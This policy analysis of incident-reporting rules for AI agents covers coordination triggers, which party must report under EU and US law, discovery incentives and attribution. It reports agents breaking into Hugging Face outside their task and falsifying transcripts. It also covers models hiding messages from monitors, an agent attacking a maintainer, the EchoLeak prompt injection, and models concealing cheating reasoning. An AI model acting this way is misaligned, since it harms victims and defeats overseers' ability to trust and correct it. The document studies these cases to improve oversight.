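Competition authorities have long had to distinguish companies that act together from companies that merely act alike. In the EU and the US, competitors break the law if they agree to fix prices, but generally not if they only watch and follow one another's prices, even if customers end up paying just as much. Economists make a related distinction between explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, in which they don't.

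German petrol stations began adopting adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to research summarised by Hammond and colleagues, the software raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors and by 9% in non-monopoly markets. They consider this strong evidence that the algorithms had learned to collude. The algorithms adapted to one another through public prices. But the stations had installed the software to respond to competitors, and there is no sign that they objected to the extra profit. This was therefore not unauthorised coordination, which is defined by what operators permit. Drivers would need a competition authority to protect them, since a station has no reason to report software that increases its profits.

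Requiring a report only when agents intended to act together, as in an agreement, is probably a poor rule. Intent works fairly well as a test for companies because their managers send emails, hold meetings and can testify. But Hammond and colleagues doubt that intent means much for a simple pricing algorithm.

More capable agents leave records that look like evidence of intent. Some of OpenAI's agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack on Hugging Face was outside their task. But written reasoning does not reliably show what produced an action, and agents had also falsified parts of their transcripts. A reporting rule that depended on intent would lead to disputes about how to interpret such passages.

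The line between communicating and not communicating is also less clear for agents. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model inside ordinary-looking text without detection 26% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. Neither had been specially trained to hide messages. These models are now several generations old, so the rates don't apply to current agents, but the better model was also better at concealment. An operator could read a whole conversation between two agents and not notice a hidden message.

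Copies of the same model can cooperate even without a communication channel. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. An agent that knows it is playing against a copy of itself may reason that the copy will make the same choice, so cooperating is better. Two companies that reached the same decision this way would look as if they had made a deal, but two copies of a model may simply have run the same calculation twice.

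A reporting rule can leave out intent, as SAFE's draft does. This is sensible because a report does not establish guilt, and investigators can consider what the agents were trying to do after they know what happened.

Investigators can also test for adaptation without deciding what an agent meant. Hammond and colleagues explain that two agents' decisions can be correlated because information passed between them or because they have a common cause. An operator can tell which by running the agents again in a sealed copy of the environment with the channel closed. Suppose agents leave their task in 18 of 20 runs with the channel open. If they still do so in 17 of 20 runs with it closed, the shared model or task is the more likely explanation. If the number falls to two, contact probably caused most of the departures. National Law Review reports that the US agencies already recommend replaying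 an incident to check that new controls would have caught it, so some operators will have the necessary tools.

### What a coordination trigger would need

The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, notes that the design of any reporting regime depends on how it defines its thresholds. For coordination, the threshold could be based on the contact, the channel, its effect, the number of agents or what they did next. Each choice would produce a different kind of false report, meaning a report on an event nobody needed to know about.

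| Trigger | Typical false report | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact between agents | An agent gets an automatic reply from a supplier's agent | Hidden messages that look like ordinary text |
| Contact through a channel that the operator did not permit | An agent reads notes left over from an earlier run | Agents planning a break-in through a permitted channel |
| A change in behaviour that a replay confirms | A chance difference between runs | Events that the operator can no longer reconstruct |
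| A minimum number of agents, such as 50 | A large but permitted team | Two agents that do serious damage |
| Unpermitted contact followed by an action outside the task | An agent that would have left its task anyway | Coordination that the operator finds before any agent acts on it |

Requiring a report for any contact between agents would produce too many reports to handle. SiliconANGLE reports that Uber runs its monitoring system across more than 200,000 agent sessions a day. If only one session in 10,000 included harmless, unplanned contact with another agent, Uber would have 20 reports a day, or about 7,300 a year. Setting a minimum number of agents would reduce the number of reports, but it has little to do with danger because the number of agents mostly reflects how many the operator started. A replay is much more precise, but it takes too long for a first report because agents behave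 differently between runs and a fair comparison requires many of them.

The last trigger in the table is the most practical for agents that belong to one operator. The operator would report when agents exchanged information through a channel it had not permitted and at least one of them then acted outside its task. The exchange alone should be reportable if the agents belong to different operators or the channel runs through an outsider's system, because the operator can then see only part of the exchange and can't shut the channel down by itself. Operators could include other unpermitted contact in periodic totals.

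Under this rule, DseWiki would have been reportable as soon as OpenAI learned that its agents were using the site without permission. The UK test would have been reportable too, because an agent had publicly offered on GitHub to collaborate, and later agents had followed the instructions it left. OpenAI's internal board would have been harder to classify on 27 June, because the answer depended on what the agents had done after reading the messages. The responders would therefore have had to find that out before letting the test continue.

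The glove agents' pooling of quotes would also be reportable, because the agents belong to different practices. A wholesaler would probably want to know that its confidential discounts were circulating. A regulator might consider such reports a waste of time, and setting a minimum loss for low-risk tasks would exclude them. But that minimum would also exclude the early stages of something worse if the same agents later began to place orders together.

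If a reporting trigger depends on whether coordination was permitted, operators have a reason to permit too much. A company that told its agents to use "any communication helpful to the task" would rarely have unauthorised coordination to report. The rule would therefore have to require specific permission for contact with another operator's agents, and a written list of permitted channels before the agents start. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend documenting both the planned arrangement of agents and the one that formed. An investigator could then compare the two without guessing what the operator had meant to allow.

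## The reporter: how the duty falls on developers, deployers and operators

If a reporting rule depends on what an operator permitted, the operator is the obvious party to report, because only the operator knows what it permitted. Most binding laws on AI incidents put the duty on the developer instead. In the case of the glove order, the developer may never have heard of the dental practice. The practice, the firm that hosts the agent and the wholesaler could all know about the order before the developer does.

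### Who reports to whom

| Rule | Who reports | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred | Disputed, probably from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | Deployer of a high-risk system | Provider first, then importer or distributor and the authority | Probably from December 2027 |
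| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developer | Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |
| US practices on control incidents | Mainly the operator | Affected parties, and centres at NIST and the NSA | Voluntary |

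Article 73 mostly addresses providers, but Article 26(5) gives deployers a reporting duty too. Suppose a clinic uses a high-risk AI system to decide which patients to see first, and the system puts a man with a heart attack at the back of the queue. If he dies, the clinic must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The authority should therefore receive reports from both the clinic and the provider. If the clinic cannot reach the provider, Article 73 applies to the clinic "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), so the clinic must file the provider's report itself.

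The EU AI Act doesn't specify how long a deployer must keep trying to reach the provider. If the provider doesn't answer on a Saturday, the clinic could wait until Monday or file at once. Filing at once is safer, since the Act lets a deployer in this position send an incomplete report and finish it later. Article 73 also requires the provider to investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. If those duties pass to the clinic too, they will be harder to meet than the duty to report, because the clinic can switch the system off but will seldom be able to repair it.

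Article 55 contains no similar duty for deployers. A software firm that builds an agent on someone else's model does not have to report incidents to the AI Office under that article, unless it modifies the model so heavily that it becomes a provider. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, that happens when the modification uses about a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Signatories of the Code of Practice promise to tell downstream companies, users and other third parties how to report serious incidents, but those parties are not required to report them.

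California and New York put the duty on frontier developers alone. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that New York exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, a limit that SB 53 lacks. New York's reports go to its Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A hosting firm or evaluator that has trained no frontier model does not have to report to either state, whatever its agents do. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the legislature's finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require additional legislation.

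A federal bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), would also place the duty to report on developers above SB 53's computing threshold, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. The bill's July text covers loss of control and stolen model weights without requiring an injury, so it would cover many more events than SB 53.

The US practices on control incidents are the only instrument in the table that starts from the operator, meaning the organisation that sets the agent's limits and supervises it. Article 3(8) of the EU AI Act instead uses "operator" for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Anthropic's published guidance for Claude uses it for a business that builds a product on the model.

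In the glove case, the model company, the hosting firm and the practice could all be operators in the European sense. Anthropic would call the hosting firm the operator. Under the US practices, who counts as the operator depends on whether the firm or the practice set the buying limit. A contract that requires "the operator" to report could therefore bind one company or three, and its drafters would do better to name the company.

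### One reporter, a chain or everyone who knows

Lawmakers can make one party responsible for reporting an incident, require each party to notify the next, or require everyone who knows about the incident to report it. Rules of all three kinds already exist, and each kind leaves different gaps.

SB 53 makes the developer solely responsible for reporting, so there are almost no duplicate reports and the state always knows whom to fine. But a developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about, and SB 53 gives it little reason to find out what its customers' agents are doing.

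The EU AI Act also requires deployers to give notice, which makes gaps in reporting less likely but duplicate reports more likely. To limit some duplication between laws, Article 73 requires providers of certain high-risk systems to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations if they already owe equivalent reports under another EU law. The same limit applies to medical devices. National authorities must also notify the Commission of every serious incident immediately, so the provider doesn't have to report it there separately.

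The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a chain of notices for data breaches. A controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Under Article 33, as it has applied since 2018, a processor that learns of a breach must notify the controller without undue delay. The controller must notify the data-protection authority within 72 hours where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. Suppose the glove agent can also see the practice's appointment book and posts patients' names on a public page. The hosting firm, as the processor, tells the practice, and the practice, as the controller, tells the authority.

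Each party in such a chain knows whom to notify, and none needs to understand the whole incident. But the authority learns of the incident only if every party notifies the next. Data-protection authorities generally treat the controller as aware once the processor has informed it, so a slow processor delays the start of the 72 hours. The chain can also produce many reports of the same fault. If a fault exposes patient data at 300 practices, the hosting firm sends 300 notices and the authority may receive 300 reports, unless the practices authorise the firm to file for them.

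The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), makes several parties responsible for reporting at once. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires more than 100 manufacturers and operators of vehicles with automated driving or advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes. A crash can qualify if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, whether or not the system caused it. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash because its software had handed control back to the driver a second before impact. The duty begins when a company has notice of the crash, and an unverified customer complaint or news report counts as notice.

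The company that built the driving system and the company that runs the cars may therefore both report the same crash. NHTSA accepts this, and its published data include a field that links reports on the same incident. It also warns against comparing companies' totals, because a company whose cars transmit data learns of more crashes than one that relies on complaints. Even when a company clearly has to report a crash, it may leave out important facts. In 2024 Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, agreed to a $1.5 million penalty because its reports on one crash had left out that the car dragged a pedestrian.

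For agents, 30 seconds would be far too short. The malicious package that Mythos 5 published was available for about an hour, and in the UK test, later agents followed instructions that an earlier one had left. A rule could instead cover any outside system that an agent contacted in the seven days before harm began there. Operators could check this without deciding who was at fault. But a popular website would appear in millions of agents' logs, so the rule would also need a minimum level of harm.

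A rough calculation shows how much the choice of design matters. Suppose three parties know about an incident, and each independently does what the law requires 80% of the time.

| Design | Chance that the authority hears | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|
| One responsible reporter | 80% | 0.8 |
| Chain of three parties | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51% | 0.5 |
| Duties on all three | 1 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 99% | 2.4 |

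The 80% figure is invented, and the assumption that the companies decide independently is optimistic. Companies that all lose business from bad news may all keep quiet, or each may assume another has reported. If all three always made the same choice, parallel duties would do no better than a single reporter. If they choose independently, though, the order of the three designs stays the same whatever the percentage. Parallel duties here produce about 1.4 duplicates per incident, which an authority can sort out easily if the reports share an identifier.

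### Four hard cases

An outside evaluator such as Irregular may hold the only full record of a break-in during a test, but neither SB 53 nor Article 26(5) requires it to report the break-in. SB 53 covers only companies that train frontier models, and Article 26(5) covers only high-risk uses. The developer may take months to confirm what happened. According to TechRadar, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

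A duty to notify only the developer would help, but it would let the evaluator's client decide who else hears about the incident. Evaluators depend on developers for access to unreleased models and often for income. It would be better for the evaluator to send the authority a short notice when it notifies the developer, and for the developer to explain the model's behaviour later. AISI notified GitHub itself, but a government body has much less to lose than a small testing company. California's whistleblower protections don't obviously help an evaluator's staff. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that they cover certain employees of frontier developers who disclose a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

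The glove agent, which one company built on another's model, is probably the most common kind of case. The model company sees an order request that looks like thousands of others. According to TechRadar, the same is true of agents in businesses generally, because the developer can see what an agent said or called, but only the business can see what those calls did. A reporting chain works fairly well here because the parties already have contracts. The practice complains to the hosting firm, which can combine 40 complaints into one notice to the model company. The chain fails if the firm decides that its own instructions caused the orders and tells nobody. Requiring every practice to report to an authority as well would fill that gap, but it would be a heavy burden on a dentist for an incident involving €4,000.

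When the agents belong to different operators, there may be no chain at all. Suppose the wholesaler also uses an agent to take orders. The practice's agent asks for 40 boxes, and the wholesaler's agent records 40 cartons of ten boxes each. Each operator has only its own half of the conversation, and each developer can blame the other's agent. If both operators report, the authority gets both sides instead of one. The two accounts will be partial and may contradict each other, but the order number shows that they concern the same event.

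An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. If its developer is anonymous or has gone out of business, a rule that covers only developers produces no report. The European fallback is more useful, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A firm that builds a high-risk system on an open model and puts it into service under its own name is that system's provider and has to report anyway, so the fallback matters mainly when a clinic has bought a finished product and its maker has disappeared.

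Even a developer that is easy to reach may have little to report, since it can't see what happens on other people's computers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces Governor Hochul's memo on signing the act. The memo mentions an incident report, "if any", from a developer about a modified frontier model. That wording suggests she didn't expect developers to report on every modified copy.

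| Case | Developer reports alone | Chain of notices | Everyone who knows reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluator | Gap if the evaluator stays silent | Works if the evaluator has to notify the developer | Two reports, from evaluator and developer |
| Agent built on another firm's model | Developer may see only an ordinary request | Works along existing contracts | Many small reports without a threshold |
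| Two operators' agents | Each developer can blame the other's agent | No link between the operators | Two partial reports to match |
| Open-weight model, developer unreachable | No report | Chain stops at the deployer | Deployer and affected party can report |

Giving each party its own duty to report leaves the fewest gaps, but requiring every party to investigate would be excessive. A rule could require each company that knows of an event above the threshold to submit only a few lines on what happened, when, and on whose system, with an order number or other identifier. The authority could then ask for a full report from whichever company can explain the event. Small deployers such as the practice could meet their duty by telling their supplier.

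### When the affected party reports

None of this helps if everyone on the agent's side is unaware of the incident or unwilling to report it. Someone who runs a malicious agent on an open-weight model will not report it, so the affected party may be the only one who can. The affected party may also be the first to know, as when Hugging Face disclosed its breach five days before OpenAI identified its own agents as the source.

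Cybersecurity law already requires many affected parties to report. Under Article 23 of the EU's NIS2 Directive, a covered company must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. In the early warning, the company must indicate whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, but it doesn't have to identify the attacker. Hugging Face could therefore have met such a duty without knowing whose agent had broken in. Whether NIS2 covers Hugging Face depends partly on whether its hosting counts as a cloud service.

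The US equivalent is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), whose reporting duties are not yet in force. CISA missed several deadlines for the rule that will put them into effect and sent a final version to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still pending on 11 November. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), but CISA has announced no date. Until then, federal civilian agencies have to report cyber incidents under existing requirements, and CISA asks other organisations to report voluntarily. Separately, defence contractors must report to the Department of War within 72 hours, and listed companies must disclose incidents to investors through the Securities and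 Exchange Commission, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* explains.

CIRCIA would reach far more organisations than any AI law. In Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026), one security executive estimated that it would cover about 316,000. The top tier of the FRONTIER Act would contain roughly five companies. Under the expected version of CIRCIA's rules, a company in one of 16 sectors, including information technology, would have 72 hours to report once it reasonably believes that a substantial cyber incident has occurred. It would be exempt if it reports to another federal agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. Most small businesses would also be exempt.

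The Hugging Face breach would be the kind of event CIRCIA covers, if the company is large enough and the data loss counts as substantial. The false police tip and the visa applications probably would not qualify, because an incident must actually jeopardise an information system or the information on it. The open-source maintainer in the UK test refused the code, so there was no compromise to report, and CIRCIA wouldn't cover a volunteer anyway.

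Reports from affected parties also give limited information about AI involvement. CISA introduced a more detailed reporting form on 9 November, partly to identify connections among attacks that seem unrelated. MeriTalk's account of the form mentions questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats, but none about AI agents. If the form has no such question, ten companies could report break-ins by agents running on the same model, and CISA might record them as ten ordinary intrusions. Adding a question about signs of an AI agent, with "unknown" as a possible answer, would take very little effort.

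The AI laws in California and New York allow outsiders to report, but only critical safety incidents. According to the legal site Counsel Stack, California must provide a reporting mechanism for both frontier developers and the public, and IRMI describes the same arrangement in New York. Outsiders have to answer the same questions as developers, including whether the incident involved internal use of a model, which Hugging Face could not have answered on 16 July. Arnold and Llerena argue that reporting should produce this kind of information, so a law shouldn't require people to have it before they report. For an outsider, a date, a description and any logs should be enough.

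In the EU, anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85. But a complaint is an allegation that someone broke the law, and the owner of a compromised website may know only that something strange happened.

### The case for reporting beyond frontier developers

The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, wants New York to collect reports from a much wider group. Matias and Zhang (2026) summarise their memo responding to the RAISE Act in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. They argue that a threshold based on computing power cannot account for agents, whose risk depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. By early 2026, people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

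Open-weight models are central to Matias and Zhang's argument. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from device to device) that adapted its strategy as it spread. No model company would see such a worm in its logs, so Matias and Zhang want reporting to span the whole supply chain. They also want common standards for reports and for analysis after an incident, cheaper ways to report, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They add that models trained by reinforcement learning have an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Reports based only on an agent's own account would therefore be worth little.

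They describe the RAISE Act as including regular audits and conditions under which a developer should not release a model, which fits the bill's first version better than the final law. The final law is narrower, which strengthens their point about coverage. The Hugging Face case weakens that point somewhat, because the year's worst known breach came from one of the largest developers. Reports from deployers would complement a better duty on developers but could not replace it.

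The practical objections are mostly about the burden of reporting. Matias and Zhang note that Meta's agent system, Muse, quickly reached more than four million users. If one user in 10,000 reported something odd each month, Muse users alone would file 400 reports a month, many of them about agents that had simply misunderstood an instruction. Small businesses and volunteer programmers have no compliance staff. Outsiders may blame the wrong model, and a competitor could file false reports.

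Some of these drawbacks are avoidable. Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws should let companies combine and anonymise reports. A public channel could group similar reports automatically and ask a person to read only the largest groups, though a single report of a serious event might then wait too long. False reports are a smaller problem if a report leads to questions first, not directly to a penalty.

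An independent body would also have to investigate the serious reports. According to ExecutiveGov, a bill that Senator Edward Markey introduced in September would create a five-member federal board, without regulatory powers, to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would still depend on someone to tell it that an incident had occurred.

### Notice by contract

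Contracts can create some of the missing duties between companies before a law does. ExecutiveGov reports that participants at NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to include incident notification clauses, audit rights and commitments on evidence. Model companies, resellers and cloud providers may hold the records that a customer needs after an incident. TechRadar advises businesses to agree on notification terms with every agent vendor. National Law Review recommends checking contract terms on notice, cooperation, confidentiality and indemnity against the federal practices. Those practices also call for model developers, evaluators and infrastructure providers to share lessons with each other.

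The hosting firm in the glove case would need two clauses. One would require the model company to warn it within, say, 24 hours of suspecting that the model had exceeded a customer's limits. The other would require the practices to tell the firm about any order they hadn't approved. Both duties should start as soon as a party suspects a problem, so that nobody can delay a notice by waiting to reach a conclusion.

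Providers of high-risk systems in the EU have a particular reason to want prompt notice from deployers, because the wording of Article 73 suggests that the provider's reporting period can start when the deployer learns of an incident. If so, a provider whose deployer waits six days to tell it has only nine of its 15 days left. For a disruption of critical infrastructure, where the deadline is two days, the provider would learn of the incident four days too late. A contract clause requiring same-day notice would be a simple way to reduce that risk.

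Companies may also hesitate to share information because it can create legal duties for the recipient. NIST's workshop slides warn against information-sharing arrangements that inadvertently trigger reporting obligations. For example, a warning from the model company could give a hospital the "reasonable belief" that starts CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period. The hospital might then prefer to receive fewer warnings. It would be better for the notice to separate confirmed facts from suspicions, so that the hospital can judge whether its own duty has begun.

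Contracts also reflect bargaining power. A hospital chain can insist on prompt notice, but a dental practice will accept the standard terms. The wholesaler has no contract with the model company, so it depends on the practice or the hosting firm to pass on a warning.

A confidentiality clause can even prevent reporting by forbidding an evaluator or customer to tell anyone what a model did. SB 53 bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures. Lawmakers could extend that ban to contracts with evaluators, deployers and other business customers. Developers could then still use contracts to protect trade secrets, but not to keep incidents from the authorities.

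## Discovery: what must be noticed, attributed and recorded before anyone can report

A company can't report an incident, or warn its customers about one, until it knows the incident has happened, and most reporting deadlines start only then. Anthropic searched its old test transcripts and had found three incidents by 24 July 2026. If California's 15-day deadline had applied to them, it would have run out on 8 August, but without the search it would not have started.

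### Why not looking can pay

Suppose searching a year of transcripts would cost a developer $100,000 and uncover one reportable break-in. Reporting it would cost another $500,000 in investigation, legal fees and lost business. If the developer doesn't search, an outsider has a 10% chance of tracing the break-in to the developer, which would cost the developer $2 million.

- Searching costs $100,000 + $500,000 = $600,000.
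- Not searching costs 10% × $2 million = $200,000 on average.

A developer that doesn't search for incidents breaks no reporting rule, because it never becomes aware of any. A penalty for incidents that a company should have found would change the comparison only if it exceeded $4 million, since 10% × ($2 million + $4 million) = $600,000. California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be too low even if it applied to incidents a developer had failed to look for.

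These figures are invented, and they leave out the benefit of fixing a fault before it does more damage. Anthropic did search, though only after OpenAI's breach became public.

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, describes a related problem called detection asymmetry. For most types of AI incident, almost nobody but the developer can see the early signs, and developers have the least institutional incentive to report them. The preprint uses this to argue for mandatory reporting. But if the duty to report applies only once the developer is aware of an incident, the developer still decides how hard to look for one.

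### When awareness begins

The main rules use different words for the start of the deadline, and few of them require a company to search.

| Rule | What starts the deadline | Duty to look for incidents |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider or deployer becomes aware of the serious incident | Yes, providers must monitor high-risk systems in use |
| EU Code of Practice | The signatory becomes aware that its model was involved | Partly, through a general duty to keep track of serious incidents |
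| California's SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | Large developers must publish how they identify incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | A determination or a reasonable belief, depending on the account | Probably as in California |
| GDPR | The controller becomes aware of the data breach | Yes, as part of keeping data secure |
| CIRCIA (expected rule) | The company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred | No |
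| US road-safety order | The company has notice of a crash, even from an unverified complaint | No |

The monitoring duty in the EU AI Act is the clearest of these, but it covers only high-risk systems, and none of the 2026 cases clearly involved one. California can penalise a large developer for ignoring its own published framework, but this creates little obligation to monitor if the framework promises little monitoring.

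Data-protection law comes closest to solving the problem. European data-protection authorities treat a company as aware once it is reasonably certain that a breach has compromised personal data, and they allow it a short investigation before that point. They also expect it to have measures for detecting breaches, so a company that never looks may be breaking a different duty.

The wording would have made a difference in the Hugging Face case. Under the Code, the deadline started on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents. If the Code had said "knew or should have known", an investigator could have asked whether OpenAI should have found the breach by 13 July, given the alert of 27 June and the takeover of the software repository in early July. Google's four months to confirm what Gemini had done would not matter under a rule that starts the deadline at confirmation, but would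 matter a great deal under one that starts it at suspicion.

Under a "should have known" standard, a company needs to know in advance how much monitoring is enough. For tests of hacking ability, a rule could require operators to check within a week whether any agent had contacted a system outside the test. Software can do most of this narrow task, and the check would have exposed nearly all the break-ins by Anthropic's models within days. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) already recommends monitoring for unexpected activity, but compliance is voluntary.

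### Working out what went wrong

Noticing an incident doesn't explain it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that safety investigators use to study human error in fields such as aviation. They treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes, which they sort into three groups:

- **System factors** stay the same wherever the agent runs. They include its training data, the feedback and methods used in training, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
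- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as an unclear task, a tool with too many permissions, or a web page with false or malicious content.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in what the agent did. It may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly, or carry out a sound plan incorrectly. The term describes behaviour and doesn't imply that agents think as people do.

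Sorting the causes helps because each group suggests a different repair. Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. The malicious email was a contextual factor, and the filters that failed to catch it were a system factor. The cognitive error is unknown. Copilot may have mistaken the hidden text for a request from its user, or it may have identified the text as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but its public notices don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

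Ezell and colleagues therefore list three categories of information that developers and deployers should have ready. They would have companies include some of it in the report and keep the rest in case investigators ask for it.

| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted extracts that bear on the incident | All inputs and outputs of every component, including the model's reasoning, with times and identifiers |
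| System documentation and access | Exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details, a log of changes, and secure access for rerunning the incident |
| Tool information | Each tool, its version, and what it allows the agent to do | What the agent tried to do with it, how it got access, the tool's state before and after, and any errors |

The log of changes is easy to neglect. When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI had to know what the update had changed before it could conclude that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

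Records of an agent's reasoning are often the best clue to why it acted, but they are not fully reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating can teach it to hide the reasoning and keep cheating.

### What one operator's log leaves out

The framework is harder to use when two operators each hold part of the record. Suppose a dental practice's agent asks for 40 boxes of gloves. The wholesaler's agent records 40 cartons of ten and replies "Order confirmed: 40", and the practice's agent accepts.

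The practice's log contains the request, the reply and the acceptance. An investigator can see that the practice's agent overlooked the missing unit, which is a cognitive error with an obvious fix. But the log doesn't show why boxes became cartons.

| Possible cause | Group | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| The practice's agent overlooked the missing unit | Cognitive error | Practice's activity log |
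| The wholesaler's agent misunderstood "boxes" | Cognitive error | Wholesaler's activity log |
| The wholesaler's ordering tool accepts only cartons | Contextual factor | Wholesaler's tool records |
| A recent update told the wholesaler's agent to round orders up | System factor | Wholesaler's log of changes |

If the practice had only its own log, it would blame its agent and repair it. The fault at the wholesaler would remain, and the next practice might receive 400 boxes too. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a more dangerous version of this problem in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. If one agent passes harmful code or instructions to another, the company that deployed the first agent would not see what happens to the second.

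Combining the two logs can also be difficult. Pustozerova and colleagues mention delays, inconsistent clocks and conflicting data as ordinary problems in such systems. Suppose the practice's agent sent a correction at 10:02:10 by its clock, and the wholesaler's agent released the order at 10:02:15 by a different clock. If the clocks may differ by ten seconds, the logs aren't enough to establish whether the correction came first, and therefore which company should pay for the extra gloves.

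### Attribution across operators

Investigators can combine two logs only if they know whose logs to ask for. Chan and colleagues propose two tools for this. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running copy of an agent, with its own user, tools and history. Identity binding links that copy, or its actions, to a person or company, much as a register links a car's number plate to its owner. The person or company's identity doesn't have to be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold it and disclose it when someone has a good reason to ask.

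Existing credentials solve only part of the attribution problem. An access token identifies an account at one service, so it can't connect what an agent did at a bookshop with what it did at a bank, or link a sub-agent to the agent that started it. Internet addresses can change, and several users can share one.

Credentials can also point to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face partly with login details that Hugging Face users had left exposed, so the account names in the logs would have led first to those users. In the UK test, one agent invented several identities. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a coding agent researched and publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code. Nobody has identified the agent's operator or model.

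An operator can't rely on an agent that has left its permitted task to show its ID, but the operator could attach the ID to everything that passes through its network gateway. According to National Law Review, the US agencies already recommend sending agents' traffic through a monitored gateway. Anthropic had allowed the agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police onto the web, so its traffic would have carried the ID and the police would have known at once where the tip came from. An attached ID wouldn't have helped Hugging Face if the agents had found a route around the gateway.

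IDs create new risks. Attackers could steal them, and a leaked record of an agent's activity would show attackers which services it uses and where to leave malicious instructions for it. IDs also need cryptographic protection against forgery. The agents on DseWiki identified themselves as OpenAI's, but anyone writing on a wiki can make that claim.

The affected party's logs are a useful check because the agent usually can't edit them. TechRadar recommends treating an agent's account of its actions as a claim and the receiving system's log as evidence. This is sensible because METR found falsified entries in some transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Deployed agents act through account permissions and access tokens, and TechRadar criticises the US practices for leaving these out of the layers that operators should monitor.

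CISA published logging guidance for federal civilian agencies in August 2026. Its main test, according to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, is whether an organisation can use its logs to detect an attack and reconstruct it afterwards. Hugging Face could reconstruct its breach in detail but couldn't tell whose agents had caused it. A volunteer who maintains an open-source project may have no logs beyond the project's public history.

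### Agents that file reports

Chan and colleagues suggest that the agents themselves could report incidents. If agents take part in a large share of online transactions, they will often be the only witnesses when another agent misbehaves. They could also report on agents that people run on their own computers, where no company monitors what happens. Existing systems accept reports only from people, so this would require a way for agents to collect and file evidence, a filter for useless reports, and a method of analysing the rest at scale.

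The filter is the difficult part. Suppose agents that work for wholesalers handle a million conversations a day, of which ten involve a real incident. The agents recognise nine of the ten but also raise a false alarm in 1% of the other conversations. The authority then receives about 10,000 reports a day, of which nine are real. If the agents reduced false alarms to one in 10,000, the authority would still receive about 100 false reports a day along with the nine real ones.

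That calculation assumes false reports are honest mistakes. Chan and colleagues warn that agents are getting better at writing convincing reports, so an attacker could flood a regulator with invented incidents to distract it from a real one. Identity binding would help, because the regulator could block an operator whose agents kept filing false reports. Agents could also report to their own operator first, which could check their claims against its logs and pass on only those it could support.

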